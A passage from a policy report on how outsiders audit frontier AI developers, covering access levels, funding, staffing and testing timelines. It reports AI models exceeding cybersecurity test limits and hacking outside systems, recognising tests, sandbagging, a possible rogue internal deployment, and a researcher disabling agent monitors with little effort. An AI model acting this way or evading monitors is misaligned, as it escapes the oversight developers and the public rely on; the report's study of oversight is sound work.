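| AAL-2 | Months of grey-box testing; internal records; staff interviews | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; expected by mid-2026 |
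| AAL-3 | Years of white-box access; power to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Wholly new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

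The difference between the first two levels matters most for now. An AAL-1 auditor trusts much of what the company says. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, uses the model's internals to look for sandbagging, and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

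The paper describes its cost figures as loose estimates, and its dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment soon. Several of its authors also work for organisations that test AI models, so they have an interest in a bigger market for audits. That doesn't make the scheme wrong, and it usefully specifies what each kind of audit would miss, which published test reports often leave out.

### What evaluators get in practice

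When Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside testing in December 2025, it fell well short of these proposals. Most evaluators had the same access as any customer. A few got early versions of models, usually only for short periods before launch. Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or a model's internals. Some companies would not promise to keep evaluators' questions out of future training, and training on those questions could spoil the test for the next model.

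Low limits on the number of questions evaluators could ask a model also slowed testing. Developers sometimes updated a model during an evaluation, or switched to a weaker version when their servers were busy, and the evaluator could not always tell. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testers without naming them. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release.

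Government institutes have had better access. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American testing bodies several versions of their safety filters and details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed an unredacted Anthropic document on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. It could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, which readers of a published system card cannot judge.

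In May 2026, Apollo Research argued that evaluators now need routine white-box access. It cited evidence that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. Developers have begun to correct for this by suppressing the relevant patterns inside the model, but outside evaluators usually cannot. Their results will therefore become less reliable than the company's own, just as customers and governments start to depend on them.

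Apollo Research asked that external evaluators get the model's raw reasoning, its activations, versions with fewer safeguards, and the ability to train it further. It also asked that they be able to use an equivalent of any tool the company has for suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested. Finally, it asked that they get any kind of access that internal testers relied on, unless the company can show that external evaluators don't need it.

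The last request is the most persuasive because a company that relied on a method in its own safety tests can hardly call that method unnecessary, although it may still have security reasons for not sharing it. Apollo Research earns its income from such evaluations, so it would benefit from wider access, but its main evidence comes from the developers' own studies.

Anthropic has since pledged to take in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling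 its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

In October 2026, METR published a critical review of the systems OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents, which showed the value of deep access. OpenAI gave METR this access voluntarily, and no American law gave METR a right to do the work.

### Who chooses, pays and approves

A company that can refuse access can also set conditions on it, such as who does the evaluation. When OpenAI set out its plans for a model with critical hacking abilities, it said that the testers would be government agencies and "select AI safety organizations", which OpenAI would choose. The EU Code requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators if they can find qualified ones, but the company still picks them.

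Payment also makes outside assessors depend on the developer. OpenAI offers all of its assessors compensation, as money or free use of its models, though some decline it. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since an evaluator may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is unwelcome. They point to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. Enron paid the firm $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave it a strong reason to keep Enron happy.

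Accountants' rules often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees. An evaluator of frontier AI would struggle to stay below that limit because there are so few developers to work for. Insurers, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry could pay evaluators instead. Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these options, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

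Changing who funds an evaluator would solve only part of the problem, because even an evaluator funded entirely by donations needs the developer's permission to test the next model. A legal right of access would probably do more for its independence than new funding.

Companies can also control what evaluators publish. In November 2025, OpenAI released excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The excerpts required testers to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval, and they treated the tester's own work, the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. One excerpt made an exception for non-commercial research on model versions that OpenAI had already released publicly.

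OpenAI says it reviews drafts to protect confidential information and check facts. It has approved detailed reports for publication by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular, but the public cannot know how many reports, if any, OpenAI blocked or evaluators toned down in advance. The approval rule also matters most before a model's release, when a bad result could most affect the company's plans.

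In September 2026, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before publication. Security researchers have long given software makers similar notice, which makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit. But delaying a finding that a company's safety claims are false mostly protects the company.

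Brundage and colleagues suggest two safeguards that would not need a new source of funds. Audit reports should list what the auditor could not examine and why. And if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can already do.

### A safe harbour for researchers

Most outside researchers have no contract with a developer. They test public products, and if a test breaks the terms of use, they risk losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow set rules. Stanford HAI notes that company policies and the US Department of Justice already give such protection to researchers who look for security flaws in ordinary software.

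Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour that would cover both lawsuits and account suspensions. In return, researchers would have to report flaws responsibly, avoid taking or misusing sensitive information and obey other laws. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had met these conditions. A company could adopt most of this by changing its terms, without waiting for new legislation.

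One objection is that a criminal caught extracting instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. The conditions help, because someone who never told the company about a flaw would struggle to prove good faith. Another objection is that a badly drafted law could leave nobody liable for harm that an audit failed to prevent. Brundage and colleagues take this risk seriously and want the protection to be narrow.

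A safe harbour would take little to set up and would probably bring in many more testers. But it would only protect people using access they already have. It would not give them access to unreleased models, raise the limit on questions or let them see a model's activations.

### The security case for limits

Developers have good reasons to be careful about access. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards and gets a product that was very expensive to build. In a project supported by Google, Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and listed seven kinds of security risk from outside testing, ranging from theft of the model to accounts that stay open after a test ends.

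Their most relevant example is LLaMA, a model that Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. Its weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. But Meta had given those researchers copies of the weights, which evaluators don't need. They can study a model's internals on site or through a controlled connection, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

Even limited access can reveal secrets. Researchers have worked out part of a commercial model's design from the word probabilities it returned, which are part of AL2. Hurel and colleagues admit that some of the other threats they describe are hypothetical, and many of their examples don't involve outside evaluators. They want developers to match the protections to the risks of each kind of test rather than impose a blanket restriction. For instance, developers could give testers only the access they need and end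 it on time.

The incidents of summer 2026 are stronger evidence for caution. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. Such tests sometimes use versions with weaker safeguards to measure the most dangerous things a model can do. In the same period, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system. Meta blamed a configuration error by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office.

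OpenAI responded by revising how high-risk tests isolate the model, handle passwords, monitor activity and decide when to stop, according to Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents*. These are sensible conditions for anyone testing a model that can break into computers. But the Hugging Face attack in July began in OpenAI's own testing, so the company's staff need the same rules. The incidents are a stronger reason to make test environments safer for everybody than to keep outsiders away.

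### What open-weight models let anyone study

Anyone with suitable computers can test an open-weight model with the same model access as AL3, and publish the results, without asking the developer. The developer cannot withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded or change it during a test, so other researchers can repeat the work on exactly the same model.

Outsiders can test open-weight models without the developer's permission, much as they can test a sample of river water. Researchers have used these models to develop many of the white-box methods that evaluators now want to apply to closed models. If a method fails to find sandbagging in an open model that researchers have trained to sandbag, a company has little reason to trust the method on a closed one.

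Testing open-weight models only partly substitutes for access to closed ones. Someone who downloads a model's weights still doesn't get its training data or the company's internal test results, and so has only part of AL3. A finding about one model also may not apply to another that was trained differently, so a critic who wants to know whether a closed model sandbags has to test that model.

Open weights also help people who want to do harm. Hurel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a tool for writing phishing messages and malicious software, whose creator built it in 2023 by retraining an open model called GPT-J. If developers released the weights of every frontier model, evaluators could test them without permission, but developers would lose control over who uses their models and with what safeguards.

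## Can outsiders match a few rich firms in compute, staff and data?

Testing even an open-weight model takes computing power and skilled staff, and the developer still keeps its own records. Outsiders are behind developers in computing power, staff and data. Donors and governments have started to provide more money, which can narrow the first two gaps. Money helps much less with data, because developers rarely sell what they know about their own models.

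### Computing power

Anthropic's stock-market filing gives an unusually clear picture of what a frontier developer spends. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that this total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

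The commitments cover future years, so the quarterly expenses, about $190 million a day, are a fairer comparison with a watchdog's budget.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably the best-funded body that tests frontier models. It has £66 million (roughly $90 million) a year, according to its *About* page. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, spent $8.2 million in 2025, according to Impala's nonprofit database entry, *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists a $22.7 million grant from October 2026 on its *Funders* page.

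| Money | Amount | Time Anthropic took to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's annual budget | about $90 million | about 11 hours |
| METR's spending in 2025 | $8.2 million | about 1 hour |
| Epoch AI's largest listed grant | $22.7 million | about 3 hours |

Anthropic's expenses include the cost of serving its customers, so the table overstates the gap in research money. But even if research took only a tenth of the total, Anthropic would spend the equivalent of AISI's annual budget on it in about five days.

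Public computing programmes are larger. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British research funder, says it has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science, though total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The National Science Foundation (NSF) is also setting up a centre to widen researchers' access to computing power (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*).

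Most of this money will go to scientists who want to use AI, and only a little to people who check the companies that build it. The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* says that the number of researchers who depend on shared computing and the price of the hardware are both rising faster than public investment. Universities have largely stopped building leading models. Companies produced more than 90 percent of the notable models that Stanford's AI Index tracked for 2025 (cited in Klosowski, 2026, *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*).

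Small buyers may also pay more for each chip. Anthropic states in its filing that computing power costs it "significantly more" on short contracts than on multi-year ones. An outside group renting chips for a single project would probably face the same difference, and it has much less bargaining power than Anthropic.

### The price of three kinds of work

Whether these gaps matter depends on what a critic wants to do. The estimates below are rough, but the differences between them are so large that better figures would hardly change how they compare.

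A reanalysis of published drug trials, like the one that raised the alarm about Avandia, would cost about $200,000 if two researchers each spent half a year on it, at a full cost of $200,000 a year per person. They could do the work on an ordinary computer.

A serious evaluation of one AI model costs somewhat more. In their auditing proposal, Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a basic audit at $300,000 to $600,000 and that of a deeper one at $1 million or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's evaluation of public models, had eleven contributors. If each had worked on it for three months at $300,000 a year, the labour would have cost about $825,000, which is similar to the audit estimates. This figure is only a rough guide, because the study covered more than one model and not everyone will have worked on it full-time.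 Computing is an additional expense, and in July 2026 Epoch AI received a $600,000 grant for computing alone.

Repeating a frontier training run would cost far more. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a good training run might use 40 percent. If the run takes 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, it would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 to $3 an hour, the chip time alone would cost $140 million to $210 million, which is more than AISI's whole annual budget and doesn't include staff, data or the failed experiments that usually come first.

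Even an outsider with the money could not repeat the training run exactly, because the developer keeps the data and the recipe secret. But outsiders seldom need to repeat it, just as the Union of Concerned Scientists acted as a nuclear watchdog without ever building a reactor. Repeating a run would mainly help answer questions about causes, such as whether a particular batch of data made a model deceptive, and researchers can study some of those questions on smaller models.

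### Staff

Paying staff is a harder problem for watchdogs than getting chips, because watchdogs and developers compete for the same people. In June 2025, Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that only a few leadership jobs commanded that kind of premium. One bonus of that size would have paid for METR's work in 2025 twelve times over. AISI has advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service but low for the industry.

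METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a series of forum posts, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that the main constraint on METR's work was hiring excellent researchers and engineers. She blamed part of the difficulty on "skyrocketing comp" at AI companies.

Universities lose people as well. Stanford's AI Index found that in 2011 industry and academia each hired about 40 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada. By 2022 industry hired about 70 percent and academia 20 percent. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build. Some people do turn the companies down, as the title suggests, and others leave them for outside bodies. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and its chief scientist and technology chief both used to work at OpenAI.

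New funding has since eased the problem for the best-known groups. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of three lines of work. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its funding update. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI. Apollo Research (2026) is instead becoming a for-profit company with a public mission, because it expects demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could serve. Part of its new business is selling safety products to developers, which may pay for more researchers but also gives it a reason to please those developers.

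These groups probably needed help least. A university laboratory or small campaign group that wants to hire one good machine-learning engineer still has to compete with the companies, and now also with METR and AISI.

### Data

A critic who wants to know how often a chatbot encourages people in a mental health crisis to harm themselves can send it a thousand invented messages and count the bad answers. But the critic can't tell how many real users send messages like that, or what happens in conversations that last for weeks. The developer can look in its logs of what people asked and what the model answered. Volunteers can donate their conversations to researchers, but they may differ from other users, and they can't supply the total number of conversations, which the critic needs to calculate a rate.

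Training records pose a similar problem. They show what data the developer trained the model on, which behaviour it rewarded and when an unwanted behaviour first appeared. Without them, an outsider can show that a model lies under certain conditions but often has to guess why. Internal test results include poor results and ones the company decided not to publish.

METR's first Frontier Risk Report shows how much a watchdog can learn when companies give it access. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used those models. Some companies also told METR about incidents they had not made public. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge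 or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

The second half of that conclusion depended on private facts. For example, METR learned enough about the models' design to establish that they could not do long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so a company reading that reasoning would probably notice a plot. An outsider with only a customer's account could not have established that limit, even with ten times METR's budget.

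As part of the same work, one METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic, trying to get past the software that monitors its AI agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. Because the test took so little staff time, METR needed Anthropic's consent much more than money.

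### If developers keep the best models for themselves

A developer can use a new model for its own research before selling it. In *Model access for third-parties*, Nardo (2026) argues that this could leave outsiders much further behind, and expects public models to trail the best internal ones by three to six months.

The argument depends on how much AI speeds up research. Nardo uses figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress, in which the best AI makes software research 2.8 times faster in June 2028. Outsiders with a model three months older would work about twice as fast as without AI, so insiders would work 1.4 times as fast as outsiders. By February 2029 the figures are 84 and 9, so insiders would work about nine times as fast as outsiders. By May 2029 they are 1,700 and 84, and insiders would work about twenty times as fast. The delay is three months throughout, but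 the gap in research speed widens because progress keeps accelerating.

These figures describe a forecast in which research speeds up explosively. If progress were steadier, and the best model sped up work fourfold while the older one sped it up threefold, insiders would work only a third faster than outsiders. Nardo also concedes that the table probably overstates the gap, because outsiders do a lot of work that AI speeds up less than programming. In early 2026, METR similarly found that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if the results were easy to check, but did much worse at tasks that needed strategic judgement. A growing gap therefore seems likely if developers hold back their best models, but a twentyfold gap is speculation.

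Nardo proposes "model access parity", under which safety researchers, auditors and similar groups could use roughly the same models as the developer's own staff. This differs from access for testing, where an evaluator may receive an unreleased model to study but have no right to use it for writing code or analysing data. When Nardo wrote in July 2026, groups such as METR and AISI were handling unreleased models but, to Nardo's knowledge, could not use the best ones for their own research. Anthropic's later pledge to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees might bring a few groups close to parity, but it would not help most of the academics, forecasters and policy groups on Nardo's list.

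Safety filters can also make released models less useful to outsiders than to staff. Nardo doubted that the filters would hold back outside researchers much, but several people who replied to the post said the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable had blocked legitimate safety research and even questions about a published paper. Others had no trouble.

The main objection to parity is security, because each extra organisation with access to a powerful unreleased model gives thieves another place from which to use it. Attackers stole a key to METR's accounts for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Nardo suggests that giving access to only three to five organisations might bring most of the benefit, which would limit this risk. But limiting access this way would also let developers pick their critics, and Nardo has no strong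 plan for persuading developers to agree to it.

### How much a small group can do

Critics have always had less money than the industries they watched. Kendall and Ford needed only enough to do their own work, which was mostly reading documents and questioning experts.

Much criticism of AI companies also requires few resources. The Midas Project, for example, didn't need special chips to notice that OpenAI's system cards lacked the promised risk tiers.

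AI tools also help small teams. A coding agent can build a test in an afternoon that might have taken an engineer weeks, and this probably matters more to a group with two engineers than to a company with thousands. But the companies have the same tools or better ones, and METR's findings suggest that the tools help less with deciding what is worth testing.

Outsiders with small budgets can challenge a company's safety claims, because a critic only has to find one flaw. For example, a single way past a monitor proves that the monitor can fail. Showing that a model is safe enough to release is much more expensive, because the evaluator has to search for many kinds of failure and know how the company uses the model. Outsiders will therefore struggle to produce a complete assessment of their own unless the company supplies much of the evidence.

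### What it means to have so few firms

Outsiders depend on a few developers for free use of their models as well as for permission to test them. METR takes no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a company withdrew its tokens or credits, the recipient would have to find the money to replace them or do less work.

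This can make critics more careful about what they ask for. In the replies to Nardo's post, one person argued that METR should not reveal whether it had special access, because other groups would then pester the companies for it, and outsiders were relying on the companies' goodwill. Others objected strongly that safety groups should not make the companies' arguments for them. A researcher at METR said the organization was "not very adversarial" with the companies from day to day, but would normally disclose in its evaluation report if a company had refused access it needed.

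Watchdogs must also decide whether to accept donations from the companies' employees. Anthropic's third-quarter expenses included $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations, so its staff could become some of the largest funders of AI safety work. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but METR now refuses them. Refusing protects its independence, but few small groups could afford to turn away that much money.

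Outside critics have faced industries of a few large firms before. Westinghouse, General Electric, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering supplied nearly all American power reactors. Four tobacco companies with more than 90 percent of the US cigarette market signed the main settlement with the states in 1998. In both cases concentration helped the critics in one way, since a single rule or settlement could change most of the industry. METR got a similar advantage when it covered four leading AI developers in one report.

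The older critics, however, had more independent sources of evidence, such as government laboratories. Frontier developers own the strongest models and the records of how people use them, and employ a large share of the people who could interpret that evidence. Public laboratories with their own computers and well-paid staff could supply some of the missing expertise, but they would still need access to the companies' data.

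## Can outside scrutiny keep pace with new models?

Outsiders with money, staff and a developer's permission still need time. The Pilgrim nuclear reactor took about five years to license and then ran for decades on essentially the same design, so its critics could spend two years proving an objection that would still apply to it. Frontier AI developers replace their best models every few months, so a two-year investigation of one would finish after the developer had replaced it.

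### How often models change

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September 2026. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two other models in the family, came 34 days later. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, followed 19 days after that. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out another 22 days later. OpenAI's top model, Astra, therefore had a successor after 75 days.

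miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blogger's list of how long outsiders had with each model, gives similar intervals for Anthropic. The company released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 56 days later and Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after that. Some releases are small updates, so 75 days is probably a better guide to the pace than the shorter gaps.

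### How long testers get

The blogger compiled the list with an AI model's help and spot-checked it against system cards and evaluators' reports. Its main entries for 2025 and 2026 are:

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
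| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These models may not be typical, because the list covers only models with a published testing period. Google DeepMind's only entry is from 2024, when it gave testers "a number of weeks". The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also put OpenAI's longest continuous access for an outside evaluator at two to three weeks.

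Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for evaluating most large-scale risks. METR first received GPT-5 exactly 20 working days before its release, but the evaluation took three weeks, and METR delivered preliminary results six days before the release. Every other period in the table was shorter than 20 working days.

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, according to TechBriefly (2025), and some worrying abilities were found only after two months. By April 2025, eight people who had tested OpenAI's newer models, as staff or outsiders, said they got "just days".

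The table shows no steady decline since then, but some testers told Axios they were now getting days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

A week is barely enough for one standard measurement. To measure how well a model handles long software tasks, METR sets up access, adjusts the software that lets the model use tools, and runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. People then check suspicious runs for cheating. The runs should take about a day in theory, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

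Outside evaluators may not have time to develop new experiments before a model launches. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

Developers could start outside testing earlier. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in 2024, when testers saw unfinished versions about two and a half months before launch. But an early version may behave differently from the one customers get, so testers would still need some time with the finished model.

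### How long institutions take

Peer review at a scientific journal often takes around six months. A major federal regulation usually takes more than a year and often several. The AEC's reactor cooling rule took two years from the start of the hearing. A large lawsuit can easily take three years to reach a verdict.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that the "time horizon" of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold in one year and about a thousandfold in three.

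| Process | Typical length | New top models, at one every 75 days | Growth in time horizon, if the trend holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test before release | Up to 3 weeks | None | Up to 1.1 times |
| Peer review | 6 months | 2 | 3 times |
| Federal rule | 2 years | 10 | 100 times |
| Major lawsuit | 3 years | 15 | 1,000 times |

The thousandfold figure depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. In January, METR (2026) gave the long-run doubling time as six to seven months, at which rate the horizon would grow by a factor of 35 to 64 in three years. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tried. But doublings compound, so changing the 3.6-month figure by 10 percent in either direction would put three-year growth at about 550 or 2,200 times.

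It is also unclear what such a long horizon would mean. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, and a thousand times that is about 14 years of full-time work. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas people rarely work for months without talking to colleagues. Even on the slower trend, much more capable models would be in use by the time a three-year lawsuit over one model ended.

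### What the time horizon shows about risk

A longer time horizon probably makes some harms easier to cause, since breaking into a well-defended network can take many steps. But the measure mostly covers software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It doesn't show whether a model can help make a biological weapon, whether it tends to deceive people or whether its safeguards work. A model that succeeds half the time may be useless for a job that needs near-certainty but good enough for a criminal who can keep trying.

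Models also do worse on messier work. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models came closer to METR's standard than those of a year earlier.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because it estimates the models' horizons from their scores on a separate index, but it is still a good reason not to treat a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary office work.

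Individual estimates are imprecise too. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra called her guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the statistical range around METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR's November figure of up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks, is close to her original guess.

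The trend is more useful to watchdogs as a guide to how quickly their tests go out of date. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Harder tests can be expensive. The head of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a tougher hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them.

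### Models at work before release

The testing periods above all end at release, but a company may start using a model well before then. OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra internally, and it was the first model the company released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model that can help build better AI, which is the ability this rating concerns, affects the outside world even if no customer ever uses it, because it speeds up the development of the next model.

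This may already be happening on a large scale. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase.

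Outsiders can't easily check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to say that they depended on redacted material.

A model can also do direct harm before release. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test in July, so an evaluation just before launch would have come too late to prevent the attack. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote on X that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad goals could cause harm during training or internal tests.

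*AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) found that rules for internal deployment seemed to be absent. A year later, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still described outside oversight as limited. It recommends that developers disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is responsible. California's confidential summaries usually arrive only every three months, during which the time horizon grows by nearly 80 percent on METR's trend.

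OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, a check for harmful or unintended behaviour, before staff can use it. Checking then is better than waiting until public release. Outside evaluators could join at the same stage, or examine a company at regular intervals whether or not it is about to launch anything, as METR did at Anthropic.

### What outlasts a model

OpenAI's own results suggest that findings about one model can stay useful after the next is released, so fast releases need not defeat outside scrutiny. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An outsider who had found these problems in September would still have had a relevant finding in November, and probably a stronger one.

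Other results go out of date sooner. OpenAI had to adjust which requests its models refuse after finding that GPT-6.2 had become less resistant to jailbreaks. A critic therefore can't assume that a safeguard that worked in one version will work in the next.

Findings about companies or training methods can last longer than findings about individual models. The Midas Project's complaint about missing risk tiers covered every OpenAI release from June to September, and it will stay relevant as long as the company leaves the tiers out. If a training method makes models cheat, evidence against the method applies to any later model trained the same way.

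Courts and regulators work slowly, so they are better suited to judging how companies test their models than whether a particular model is dangerous. If a judge or regulator spends two years deciding whether GPT-6 Astra is dangerous, the model will be obsolete by the time they rule. A rule requiring companies to give outside testers 20 working days, or to test models before using them internally, would still apply to later models.

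Developers can also fix a model much faster than a utility can rebuild a reactor. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, after users complained that it flattered them too much. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its rules for high-risk tests after outside partners found that its models had exceeded the limits of one such test. Open-weight models are the exception, because a developer can't recall them.

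OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra system card six days after publishing it. It clarified how it had tested alignment and added to the limitations, including that an absence of observed failures does not prove the model reliable. OpenAI gave no reason for the changes, so it is unclear whether outside criticism played a part.

Even when a developer fixes a flaw quickly, outsiders can have too little time to check the fix. Before GPT-5.5's release, AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that its own outside testing campaigns confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final version. AISI's finding probably made the model safer, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of how much.

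The Midas Project made its first complaint after OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, alleging that the model lacked the safeguards the company had promised. OpenAI has since released several models that are more capable.

Developers could give outsiders more time. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking ability. OpenAI could also delay a model for a few weeks so that an outside evaluator can test the final version.

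## What changes when the companies themselves warn of catastrophe?

For decades, tobacco companies publicly disputed evidence that their own scientists accepted, so proof of what the companies knew gave critics a very strong case. Critics of frontier AI developers are in a different position, because several of the developers' leaders openly say that AI could cause a catastrophe.

### How tobacco companies created doubt

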